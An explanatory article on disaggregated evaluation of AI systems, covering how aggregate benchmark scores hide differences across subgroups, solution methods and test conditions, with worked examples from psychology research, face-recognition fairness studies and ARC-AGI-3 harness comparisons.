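# Disaggregated evaluation of AI systems: splitting scores by strategy, subpopulation and shortcut use

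## What an aggregate score is and what it can hide

Disaggregated evaluation splits an AI system's test results into parts and scores each part separately. Most published results are averages, and two systems with the same average can fail on different people or different kinds of problem. They can also reach their correct answers by different methods, some of which will not work outside the test.

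AI systems are usually tested on benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of problems, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. A run is one attempt by one system at one item, and it earns a score, most simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An aggregate score is one number that summarises the scores over many items or runs, usually an average. When the scores are ones and zeros, the average is the share of right answers, or accuracy. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, is scored this way. The system gets the point if its short answer matches the stored one exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% of them used exact matching for at least part of the scoring.

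The vocabulary varies. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "trial" for a single attempt and "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations given to a model.

An aggregate score doesn't separate variation between items from variation between repeated runs of the same item. Suppose a system attempts every item ten times and scores 70%. It may solve 70% of the items every time and the rest never, or it may solve every item seven times in ten. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, gives a real example. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on a task about spotting invalid arguments. Their results on the table problems were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but varied more between questions, than their results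 on the argument task.

### Why evaluators report one number

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) criticize average scores in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, but call their use "understandable" because they let a reader see a system's performance at a glance and compare it with another's. A full breakdown of twelve models over forty categories has 480 scores and doesn't give an overall ranking.

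An average over many items is also statistically stable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error, roughly how far the measured share tends to be from the share on the whole pool, is then √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. For a score of 70% on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 73%. For 70% on a part with only 50 items, the standard error is 6.5 points and the interval is 57% to 83%. Scores on small parts are therefore less precise than the total, and anyone who reads them as equally precise will mistake noise for real differences.

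That stability has limits. When several questions share one reading passage, the answers are not independent, and on one such benchmark Miller found a true standard error about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

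Another reason is that the average is often all that anyone outside the developer has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks in one statistical model, uses average scores as its input partly because item-by-item results for many of the benchmarks are not public.

### One total, many breakdowns

A stratum is one of the non-overlapping parts into which an evaluator divides the results before scoring them separately. If every item belongs to exactly one stratum, then:

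**overall accuracy = sum over strata of (share of items in the stratum) × (accuracy in the stratum)**

An aggregate score is the average of the scores on each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of the items, because the right answers in the strata add up to the total number of right answers. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write it as μ = Σ wᵢ Ψ(f; Aᵢ), where wᵢ is the share of items in stratum Aᵢ and Ψ(f; Aᵢ) is the performance of model f on that stratum.

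The total supplies one equation, and there are as many unknowns as strata. Take an invented benchmark with 800 items in English and 200 in Swahili, on which a system scores 70%. All of these fit:

| Accuracy on the English items | Accuracy on the Swahili items | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 65% | 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 0% | 70% |

The bottom row is an example of a general rule. A system can fail every item in a stratum if the stratum's share of the test is no larger than the overall error rate. At 70% overall accuracy, such a stratum can contain up to 30% of the items, and at 95%, up to 5%.

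Burnell and colleagues describe a well-known real system that labelled faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They add that retesting it on light-skinned faces alone would raise the accuracy sharply, though the system would be no better at the job. The retest would change only the shares in the identity, not the stratum accuracies. Similarly, the system in the third row of the table would score 55% on a test with equal numbers of English and Swahili items, and 77.5% on one with 95% English items.

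Somebody always chooses the weights in an aggregate score, often without noticing. Many headline figures are averages of averages, and *What are the best systems?* (2022) separates the two steps, averaging first over the items within a task and then over tasks. Suppose a system gets 80% on a task with 900 items and 40% on a task with 100 items. Pooling the items gives 76%, while weighting the tasks equally gives 60%. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, weights tasks equally, and Burnell and colleagues point out that a sports-understanding task then counts for as much as one on causal reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two arbitrary halves roughly doubles the benchmark's influence in its model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting results, labels the "Mean score" of one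 well-known suite as a summary and excludes it from any further average.

The weights an aggregate score gives to different kinds of test items can decide which system scores higher. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted test items by subject and compared models pair by pair. In 29.5% of the pairs, the model that did better on science did worse on art and sports.

How badly an average misleads depends on the benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 36 models to measure how evenly performance spread over the parts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and then thinned out the over-represented parts. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed comparatively stable, but accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, shifted substantially, and the shifts were often statistically significant. They defined the parts by grouping items on which a model's predictions looked alike,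 so a benchmark that looks even on that split could still be uneven across, say, two languages or two age groups.

Averages of *changes* hide things in the same way. If half the items get worse after an update and the other half improve by as much, the average change is zero. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examined data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark items, covering 32 model-benchmark pairs. Across these pairs, the overall score moved by a median of 0.7 points, while the average movement of individual items, ignoring direction, had a median of 6.8 points.

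### What to split by

An evaluator can split results by subpopulation, meaning the group of people or cases that the inputs concern, such as speakers of one language or patients over seventy. They can also split results by a feature of the item or test condition, such as the topic, the length of the question, or whether the system had web access. A third option is strategy, or solution method, which is how the system reached its answer on an item, regardless of whether the answer was right.

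Subpopulations and item features are fixed before the system runs. The evaluator can label every item in advance, and the labels apply to every system tested, so the shares in the identity are the same for all of them. Strategy is determined during the run, so its shares can differ between systems. One system may work out nearly every answer, while another may look up a third of them. The shares can also differ between runs of the same system, because it may use different strategies on the same item.

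A test item doesn't show which strategy a system used to answer it. The evaluator has to infer the strategy, for instance from the transcript (the full record of a run, with its messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and outputs) or from how altering the question affects the answer. A breakdown by strategy is therefore only as good as that inference. The psychologist Allen Newell made it a rule never to average over methods, but evaluators may be tempted to skip the breakdown because it depends on inference.

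### Shortcuts, remembered answers and construct validity

An intended method is any way of solving an item that uses the ability the item was written to test, and an item may have several. A shortcut is a strategy that earns credit without using that ability. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognised cows well in pasture but failed when the cow stood on a beach, because they had relied heavily on the grass. Melanie Mitchell's *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024) describes a system that identified malignant skin cancers partly by the ruler in the photograph, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

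A remembered answer is one that a system reproduces from its training data or looks up instead of working out. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the item is meant to test. It is a shortcut on a problem whose author wanted a derivation, but not on a question about the boiling point of ethanol, which tests recall. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes the same distinction.

Both terms rest on the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability or property that people say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. In Bean and colleagues' analysis of GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is exact match. They judge the benchmark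 generally valid for grade-school maths but are more doubtful of claims that it measures "logical reasoning".

People can use the same score to make a narrow claim or a broader one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, therefore treats validity as a property of how people interpret the scores, not of the test itself. Mitchell points out that beating humans on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" does not show that a system is better than them at reading comprehension.

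### Two models with 700 right answers

Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 mathematics problems whose authors wanted the answers worked out. Each gets 700 right. A works out all 700. B remembers the answers to 300, works out 400 of the other 700, and gets the remaining 300 wrong. Split by strategy, the identity gives:

- A: 1.00 × 70% = 70%
- B: 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 57.1% = 70%

On fresh items of the same kind and difficulty, which neither model has seen, A should again score about 70%. B will have no remembered answers to use, so its score depends on how many of the 300 remembered problems it could have solved unaided. It should score about 40% if it could have solved none of them, and match A if it could have solved them all. If the remembered problems were as hard for B as the rest, the forecast is its success rate on the other 700, which is 400 out of 700, or about 57%. The 40%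 of the original test that B worked out is therefore the bottom of the range, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast.

Error bars do not reveal the difference, because Miller's formula gives both models the same interval, 67% to 73%. B's likely score on fresh items is well outside it. The formula treats the test items as a random draw from the pool of similar problems, but B already has the answers to 300 of them. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on this fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A and B have the same benchmark accuracy, but their generalized accuracy probably differs by about 13 points.

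Both models scored 70% by answering 700 of these questions correctly, so a business whose customers ask these very questions has no reason on this evidence to prefer A. A business that meets new problems every day does have a good reason to prefer A, but the score doesn't show it. The score can even rank the models in the wrong order for new problems. If B had remembered 350 answers and still worked out 400, it would have scored 75% and ranked above A, but its expected score on new questions would have been about 62%. Geirhos and colleagues give a similar example of two history students, in which Bob, who memorized the chapter, is likely to get better grades than Alice, who tried to understand it.

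For a safety evaluator, the harm from this mistake depends on what the score is used to show. If the 70% is used as evidence that a model is competent enough to check calculations nobody else will check, B's score overstates the case for trusting it. If the test measures a dangerous skill, the same score overstates what B could do with a new problem, so the evaluator errs on the side of caution. B's remembered answers can still be dangerous, though, because a hazardous procedure works as well from memory as from first principles.

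In the example, we know which answers B remembered. A real evaluator starts with two scores of 70% and has to find out whether any answers were remembered. One way is to use contamination tests, which look for signs that a system was previously exposed to the items or their answers.

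## When averaging over solution methods misleads

Allen Newell's rule against averaging over methods comes from *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), his commentary on the papers at an experimental psychology symposium. Newell asked why so many good experiments added up to so little. Part of his answer was that experimenters often didn't know how their subjects were doing the task. He pointed out that one person can do the same task by radically different methods, depending on their goal, what they already know and small details of how the experiment rewards them.

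He argued that to predict what someone will do, a researcher needs to know the person's goals, the structure of the task and the fixed properties of the person's mind. These narrow down the methods the person could use, and the researcher can then predict the behaviour from the method. He concluded that researchers should know which method their subject is using and "never average over methods". Averaging over them produces "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity", meaning a pattern that comes from mixing the methods and describes none of them.

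A classic example is the learning curve. Suppose five people are learning the answer to a question, and each goes from always wrong to always right in a single step. One makes the step after the first trial, another after the second, and so on. The share of right answers is then 0% on the first trial, 20% on the second, 40% on the third, and 100% by the sixth. The average rises steadily by 20 percentage points per trial, even though each person learned in a single step.

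Newell found that averaging had nearly given a misleading result in one of the symposium papers, David Klahr's study of how quickly people can tell the number of points in a small set. At one stage of the analysis, each additional point seemed to take 66 milliseconds. Klahr then excluded the trials on which people had moved their eyes, looked at a single person's data, and got 25 milliseconds. Because he made both changes, eye movements may not explain the whole drop. Newell also asked whether 25 was the final figure, since people can use different methods on trials that look alike.

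### Children's addition

The psychologist Robert Siegler found a spurious regularity in research on how young children add. For about fifteen years, psychologists had widely accepted the "min" model, in which a child starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller one. For 3 + 6, the child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". If children do this, their solution times should rise linearly with the smaller number. Researchers had confirmed that prediction in Europe and North America, for groups and for individual children.

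In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler describes an experiment he published in 1987. He timed children's answers and asked how they had reached them. When he pooled all the trials, the times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number. But the children reported using the min method on only 36% of trials. They described five methods, including recalling the answer and counting up from one, and most children used at least three.

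Siegler then split the times by reported method. When children said they used the min method, the model explained 86% of the variance in solution times and predicted them better than it had the pooled times. When they reported other methods, it always explained less than 40%.

The pooled times fit a method that children used on about a third of trials, possibly because the mix of methods changes with the problem. Children mostly recall the answer when both numbers are small and mostly count from one, which is slower, when both are large. In the invented figures below, recall always takes 2 seconds, counting from one always takes 8, and nobody uses the min method.

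| Smaller number | Share recalled | Share counted from one | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 2.6 s |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 3.8 s |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 5.0 s |
| 4 | 30% | 70% | 6.2 s |

The average rises by exactly 1.2 seconds at each step, as the min model predicts, although neither method gets slower. As problems get harder, a language model's accuracy could fall smoothly in the same way, if the model remembered the answers to many of the easy problems but few of the hard ones.

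### Why a better system can score lower

When an evaluator splits a test by a feature of the items, each group makes up the same share of the test for every system, so a system that does better in every group must also do better overall. This is not guaranteed when the evaluator splits by solution method, because systems can use each method on different shares of the items.

Suppose two systems take the same test, and each either derives an answer or guesses:

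| | Derived answers | Guessed answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% of items, 60% right | 20% of items, 10% right | 50% |
| System B | 50% of items, 70% right | 50% of items, 20% right | 45% |

System B is ten points more accurate than system A when both derive the answer and when both guess, but five points less accurate overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. It happens here because deriving works much better than guessing for both systems, and A derives more often.

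The gap between two systems can be separated into a part due to accuracy and a part due to the mix. Let wᵢ and vᵢ be the shares of items on which A and B use method i, and aᵢ and bᵢ their accuracies with it. Then:

**A's score − B's score = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) + Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)bᵢ**

The accuracy part is 0.8 × (60 − 70) + 0.2 × (10 − 20), which is −10 points. The mix part is 0.3 × 70 − 0.3 × 20, which is +15 points. The two parts add up to A's 5-point lead. For strata based on item features, w and v are equal, so the mix part is zero.

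Dutch pupils' results in complex division fell between the national assessments of 1997 and 2004, apparently because both the mix of strategies and the accuracy of each strategy changed. Fagginger Auer (2016), in *Solving multiplication and division problems*, reports that pupils used the traditional written procedure less in 2004, and that answers with no written working increased by almost as much. Researchers took those answers to be mental arithmetic, which was far less accurate. Hickendorff, Heiser and colleagues (2009), in *Solution Strategies and Achievement in Dutch Complex Arithmetic*, examined the pupils' strategies in both years and found that each of the three main strategies was significantly less accurate in 2004 than in 1997. A school couldn't have learned from the national average alone whether to get pupils to write more down or to teach the procedures better.

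A similar problem affects techniques for repairing a language model's failed answers, because a technique's overall success rate depends partly on which failures it was given. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes three kinds of failure: the model reaches its output limit before answering, stops without an answer the marking program can read, or gives a wrong answer. A model cut off by the limit can be allowed to continue, but a completed wrong answer may need revising or checking. In 2,550 outputs, the mix of these outcomes varied substantially between tasks and models.

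### The systems chose which items to derive

It is tempting to conclude that B is the more skilled system and simply guesses too often. But B's 70% and A's 60% come from different items, because each system derived the answers to some items and guessed the rest. Suppose the test has 100 items and the full results look like this:

| Items | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easiest | derives, 35 right | derives, 35 right |
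| 30 in the middle | derives, 13 right | guesses, 8 right |
| 20 hardest | guesses, 2 right | guesses, 2 right |
| Total | 50 right | 45 right |

These results produce the percentages in the earlier table, yet B is no better than A at anything. The two systems do equally well when they use the same method on the same items. On the 30 middle items, A derives its answers, which lowers its average for derivation, while B guesses, which raises its average for guessing. Here the overall score ranks the systems correctly and the breakdown by method is misleading.

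So an evaluator who follows Newell's rule can still go wrong by comparing accuracies within each method. Comparing two systems only on items where both used the same method partly fixes this. Here that would reveal the tie, but it would leave out the 30 of the 100 items that separate the systems.

### Imposing the method

A better remedy is to control which method people use. *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication* (Siegler and Lemaire, 1997) did this with the choice/no-choice method. People first solve a set of problems however they like, then solve comparable sets, each with one required method. The free condition shows how often people choose each method, and the imposed conditions show how well each one works when everyone uses it on every problem. This way, a method can't look good merely because people saved it for easy problems.

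Siegler and Lemaire asked 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds to multiply large numbers in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Differences in speed and accuracy between the methods were the strongest predictors of which one people chose for a problem. Both age groups did better when they could choose the method than when they couldn't.

Fagginger Auer used the design with 162 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12. They solved three matched versions of eight division problems, first freely, then once entirely in their heads and once with written working, with the order of the imposed conditions varied between pupils. These are the shares of right answers:

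| | Mental | Written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Imposed method | 53% | 66% | 13 points |

The free condition made mental arithmetic look better than it was, because the pupils chose when to use it. They used it on 56% of attempts at problems like 47 ÷ 2 but only 18% of attempts at problems like 308 ÷ 14. An evaluator who split the free results by method would have underestimated the gap by half.

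The pupils also often chose badly. Fagginger Auer counted a choice as good if the chosen method was the one that gave that pupil a right answer fastest in the imposed conditions. Neither method gave a right answer in a third of cases. In the rest, pupils chose the worse method 38% of the time. Pupils of below-average ability who chose mental arithmetic got 40% of problems right, but they got 50% right on matched problems when they had to write down their working. Siegler and Lemaire's adults gained from having a choice, but an evaluator can't assume that a system will pick the method that suits it best.

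Rare use of a method doesn't show that someone is bad at it. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* reports that adults it calls perfectionists successfully recalled answers from memory much less often when they were free to choose a method than when they had to use recall. The same caution applies to a safety test that counts how often a model uses a dangerous method when it is free to choose. A low count is evidence about what the model tends to do, but the evaluator needs to require the model to use the method to find out whether it can.

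Some methods are easy to impose on an AI system. The evaluator can run the same items with web access optional, with it switched off, and with an instruction to look everything up. Switching off access rules out web searches, but the system may not follow the instruction, so the evaluator still has to check what it did. An imposed condition can also include more than one method. Fagginger Auer's mental and written conditions each contained five kinds of strategy, from standard procedures to repeated subtraction, so the 13-point gap is itself an average over methods.

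### Does the method matter if the answers are right?

Someone choosing a system may care only whether its answers are right, not how it gets them. For many buyers that is reasonable. If the test items are a fair sample of the buyer's problems and the system will work under the same conditions, A's 50% is the reason to prefer it to B. Newell wanted to explain how the mind works, which a buyer doesn't need to do.

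The reply is weaker when the buyer can influence the method. A buyer who could make B derive every answer would need a trial under that condition to see how well it did, because neither the overall score nor the breakdown measures this. The method also matters when some wrong answers do more harm than others, because a derived answer may come with working that a colleague can check, and a guess does not.

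The average already has the right weights if the mix of methods is the same in use as on the test, but small changes in the problems can shift that mix a long way. Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins gave 4- and 5-year-olds addition problems over about thirty sessions. When they introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one, use of the min method rose in two sessions from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted. The children kept using it when ordinary problems returned.

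Overall scores can mislead even when the mix of methods stays the same, if one method stops working. Suppose A and B took a multiple-choice test, but the job requires them to write their own answers, so guesses are never right. If both still derive and guess on the same items, and their derivations succeed as often as before, A falls from 50% to 48% and B from 45% to 35%. A's lead grows from 5 points to 13, which the buyer could not have predicted from the two overall scores.

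A more serious objection is that the labels may be wrong. Some children in Siegler and Jenkins's later study said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Siegler's 1987 results support self-reports on the whole, because the min model predicted times well only on the trials where children said they had used it, but they don't show that every report was right. Siegler and Jenkins also used video recordings to decide which method a child had used, and Fagginger Auer relied on written work where there was any. A language model's account of its own method needs outside checks for the same reason.

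Random labelling errors tend to make methods look more alike. In the example, B derived 50 answers with 35 right and guessed 50 with 10 right. If an evaluator mislabels a random fifth of each group, the "derived" group will contain 40 derived answers and 10 guesses, with about 30 right, or 60%. The "guessed" group will have about 15 right, or 30%. The measured gap is then about 30 points, while the true gap is 50. Errors that aren't random can widen or narrow the gap, for example if the evaluator assumes that wrong answers were guesses. The overall score stays at 45% because it doesn't depend on the labels, so it is worth reporting beside any breakdown by method.

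### When averaging over methods is harmless

"Never" is too strong for most evaluations. An average over methods is safe to use in these situations:

- The evaluator only wants to know how often the system will be right, any method is acceptable, and the test matches the system's future work in both its problems and its conditions.
- The system is equally accurate with every method, on the test and in use. A different mix would then give the same score.
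- Two systems used the same method as each other on every item. The method strata then have equal shares and contain the same items for both systems, so the one that is better in every stratum is also better overall.
- One system's least accurate method is more accurate than the other's most accurate method. No mix of those accuracies can reverse the ranking, though the accuracies themselves may change on new items.
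- Almost all the answers come from one method. If a share s of the answers comes from other methods, the overall score can't differ from the main method's accuracy on the items where the system used it by more than s. With 3% of answers from other methods, the difference is at most 3 points.

An evaluator can often check that other methods are rare without labelling every answer. If they examine 300 randomly chosen answers and all came from the main method, the 95% upper limit on the share from other methods is about 1%, provided they can recognise those methods.

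## Deciding what the score must support and what to split it by

An evaluator can split one set of results in hundreds of ways, and most of the splits won't change anyone's mind. Which splits are useful depends on the claim the score is meant to support, so it helps to write down that claim first and then ask which breakdown could prove it wrong.

### Four claims about one system

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) describes an image classifier that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It was recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, because most of the positive training images contained one. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance dropped by over 20%.

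A hospital might want to know whether such a classifier can detect a collapsed lung at all, whether it usually does, whether it will on new cases, and whether it does for every kind of patient.

To show that the classifier can detect a collapsed lung, the evaluator needs only a few successes that luck can't explain, and failures elsewhere don't matter. Splitting the images by whether they show a chest drain could overturn the claim. If every success came from an image with a drain, the successes don't show that the classifier can detect a collapsed lung. A split by patients' age is irrelevant here. Showing that a system *can't* do something is much harder, because a success under a single untried condition would refute the claim.

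"Usually" is a claim about frequency, so whether it is true depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of collapsed lungs when there is a drain and 60% when there isn't. If 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test have drains, it finds 88% of them. If only 20% of the collapsed lungs in the clinic have drains, it will find 67% there. A stratum can cause this kind of error only if its share differs between the test and the clinic and its accuracy differs from that of the other strata, so the evaluator can ignore strata that don't meet both conditions.

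For language models, one of the first two claims is often true when the other is false. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Phuong and colleagues, who repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from outputs the models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to.

If a score must support claims about new cases, the evaluator should separate items the system might have seen from items it can't have seen. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming-contest problems from the site Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems added later. Splitting the older problems by topic or length wouldn't have revealed this, because GPT-4 could have seen all of them. New cases can also differ in kind from the test items. AIME, a mathematics exam,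 bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle. Bean and colleagues warn that AIME results wouldn't predict performance with larger numbers.

A claim that a system works for everyone is false if the system fails for one group, however small. To test it, the evaluator needs the worst-stratum score, which is the lowest score of any group, regardless of the average or each group's share of the test. The groups have to include combinations of characteristics as well as single ones, because errors can be more frequent in a combination. For example, three commercial systems that classified faces by gender made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall.

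### Saying what the ability is

Before choosing strata, the evaluator must also say what the system is supposed to be able to do. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels. For a mathematics test, the background concept might be "mathematical reasoning" in all its everyday senses. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "working out the answer to a word problem that takes several steps". The measurement instrument is the set of problems and the marking rule, and the instance-level measurements are the marks for individual answers. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

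It is hard to choose strata without defining what the test measures. If the definition includes understanding a wordy question, long questions are a legitimate part of the test. Otherwise, they interfere with the measurement, and the evaluator should split the score by question length to see how much they lower it.

Many benchmark authors leave such questions open. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence that they measured what their authors said. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

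The definition of an ability can supply the groups to split its score by. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed treat the ability as a composite of several others, and they recommend measuring the parts separately. GSM8K's creators attribute the difficulty of its grade-school word problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much it demands of each.

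We can check whether such labels separate two abilities by looking at how scores correlate across models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track scores on tests of other abilities less closely (discriminant validity). If models' scores on some "reasoning" problems track their "reading" scores as closely as their scores on other "reasoning" problems, the labels probably haven't separated two abilities.

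Safety benchmarks can fail this check. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticised benchmarks, and grouped the problems under nine headings, including weak construct validity. In one of these publications, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, so a higher score may only mean that the model is more capable. Because Eriksson and colleagues selected papers that mainly criticised benchmarks, their review is better evidence of the range of problems than of how common each one is.

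### Features and weights

Burnell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by "features of the problem space", properties of the items that researchers expect to affect performance or have shown to affect it. On a spatial reasoning benchmark built to vary such features, systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on those about "top" and "bottom".

A breakdown can also change what a hospital should do. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet missed several cancers that all six had found. These errors suggest that patients would benefit from having both the system and radiologists, even though the overall result alone might suggest replacing the radiologists.

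Evaluators can split scores by a feature only if the test contains enough items that vary on it. Collecting a large dataset and setting aside a random part for testing, as is usual, doesn't guarantee this, so Burnell and colleagues want test designers to vary the important features deliberately and label every item. They acknowledge that labelling takes a lot of work, and say evaluators should weigh that effort against the consequences of the system failing.

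The equal task weights that Burnell and colleagues criticise in the BIG-bench leaderboard can also mislead a buyer. Suppose a model scores 90% at drafting emails, 80% at summarising reports and 40% at checking invoices. Its equally weighted average is 70%, but it would get only 49% right in a firm where checking invoices makes up 80% of the work and the other two tasks 10% each.

The right weights depend on the claim the score must support. A claim that the system usually succeeds requires weighting each task by the share of use it will have. A claim that the system can do something, or that it works for everyone, needs no weights, because success in a single stratum can establish the first and failure in a single stratum can refute the second.

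### Design choices when the strata are groups of people

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the decisions behind an evaluation that compares a system's performance across groups of people, using face recognition as its main example.

An evaluation can be exploratory, meant to find possible differences, or confirmatory, meant to test a stated hypothesis. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for everything else that could affect performance. This is so difficult that Barocas and colleagues think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best read as exploratory.

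People may trust an evaluation more when outsiders run it, but outsiders can usually see only a system's inputs and outputs. Developers can test each component, though they often don't publish what they find.

Testing the whole system is the best way to find failures that will harm users, while testing a component can help explain them. But a component test can miss failures that happen earlier. A system has to detect a face before it can identify it, so an evaluator who tests identification only on detected faces will overlook people whose faces the system never detected. Outsiders can sometimes infer which component is at fault. Researchers compared how five speech-recognition systems transcribed Black and white speakers saying the same words. The systems made more errors for Black speakers, and because the words were the same, the researchers could be fairly sure that the part that models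 sound was responsible.

Splitting scores by race and gender matters because poor performance for some groups can add to existing injustice, but guessing either from a photograph can be wrong and can offend the person. Skin tone and hairstyle are easier to observe, but results for them don't directly support conclusions about race or gender.

The evaluator must then decide how to handle other factors, such as lighting. They can test under the conditions in which the system will be used, but lighting may then differ between groups. They can test everyone in good light, but poor light worsens face detection more for people with darker skin, so this would hide a real difference. The most informative option is to test every group under several kinds of lighting, which needs far more data.

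Existing datasets are cheap but may contain few people from the groups of interest. Gender Shades, a study of gender classifiers, found that women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one standard face dataset and 4.4% of another. The researchers built a new dataset from photographs of members of six national parliaments. Records from a system already in use reflect its real users but may not say which group each person belongs to. Recruiting people directly lets the evaluator ask them which groups they belong to, get their consent and pay them, but it costs the most and puts more of the work on groups that are already disadvantaged.

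Privacy limits disaggregated evaluation, because finding out whether a system fails a group requires recording who belongs to it, and that record can be used to harm them. Some people may not want the evaluation to happen at all. A licence to use a photograph doesn't show that the person in it agreed, because the photographer usually chose the licence. Publishing the data lets others check the results, but it also lets them misuse the data. Gender Shades shared its dataset only for non-commercial research, so companies that wanted to test their own classifiers on it had to build a similar one.

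The choice of metric can make the same difference look large or small. Suppose a face-recognition system that unlocks an office door recognises 99% of female employees and 90% of non-binary employees. Those figures look close, but non-binary employees are locked out ten times as often. The evaluator should also count how often the system lets strangers in, since that error harms the employer rather than the employees.

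### One model, two scores on the same day

Evaluators can also split results by test condition, such as the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model receives at each step. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

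ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue them.

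The two headline scores also come from different reasoning efforts, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses' scores differ by 36 points at "max" effort and 45 points at "high" effort. Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 points with the other. An evaluator who tried only one harness would therefore have misjudged how much effort matters with the other.

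The 62.7% score supports comparisons between models, because ARC Prize gives every model the same interface. The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra can solve these games, and is the better guide to what customers would get on similar games with OpenAI's features switched on. Neither score supports a claim about open-ended work. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

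OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness is fairer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that evaluators should use the settings that customers use. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the minimal interface. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but its argument is sound for anyone asking what Sol can do, because 13.3% was not the limit of Sol's ability.

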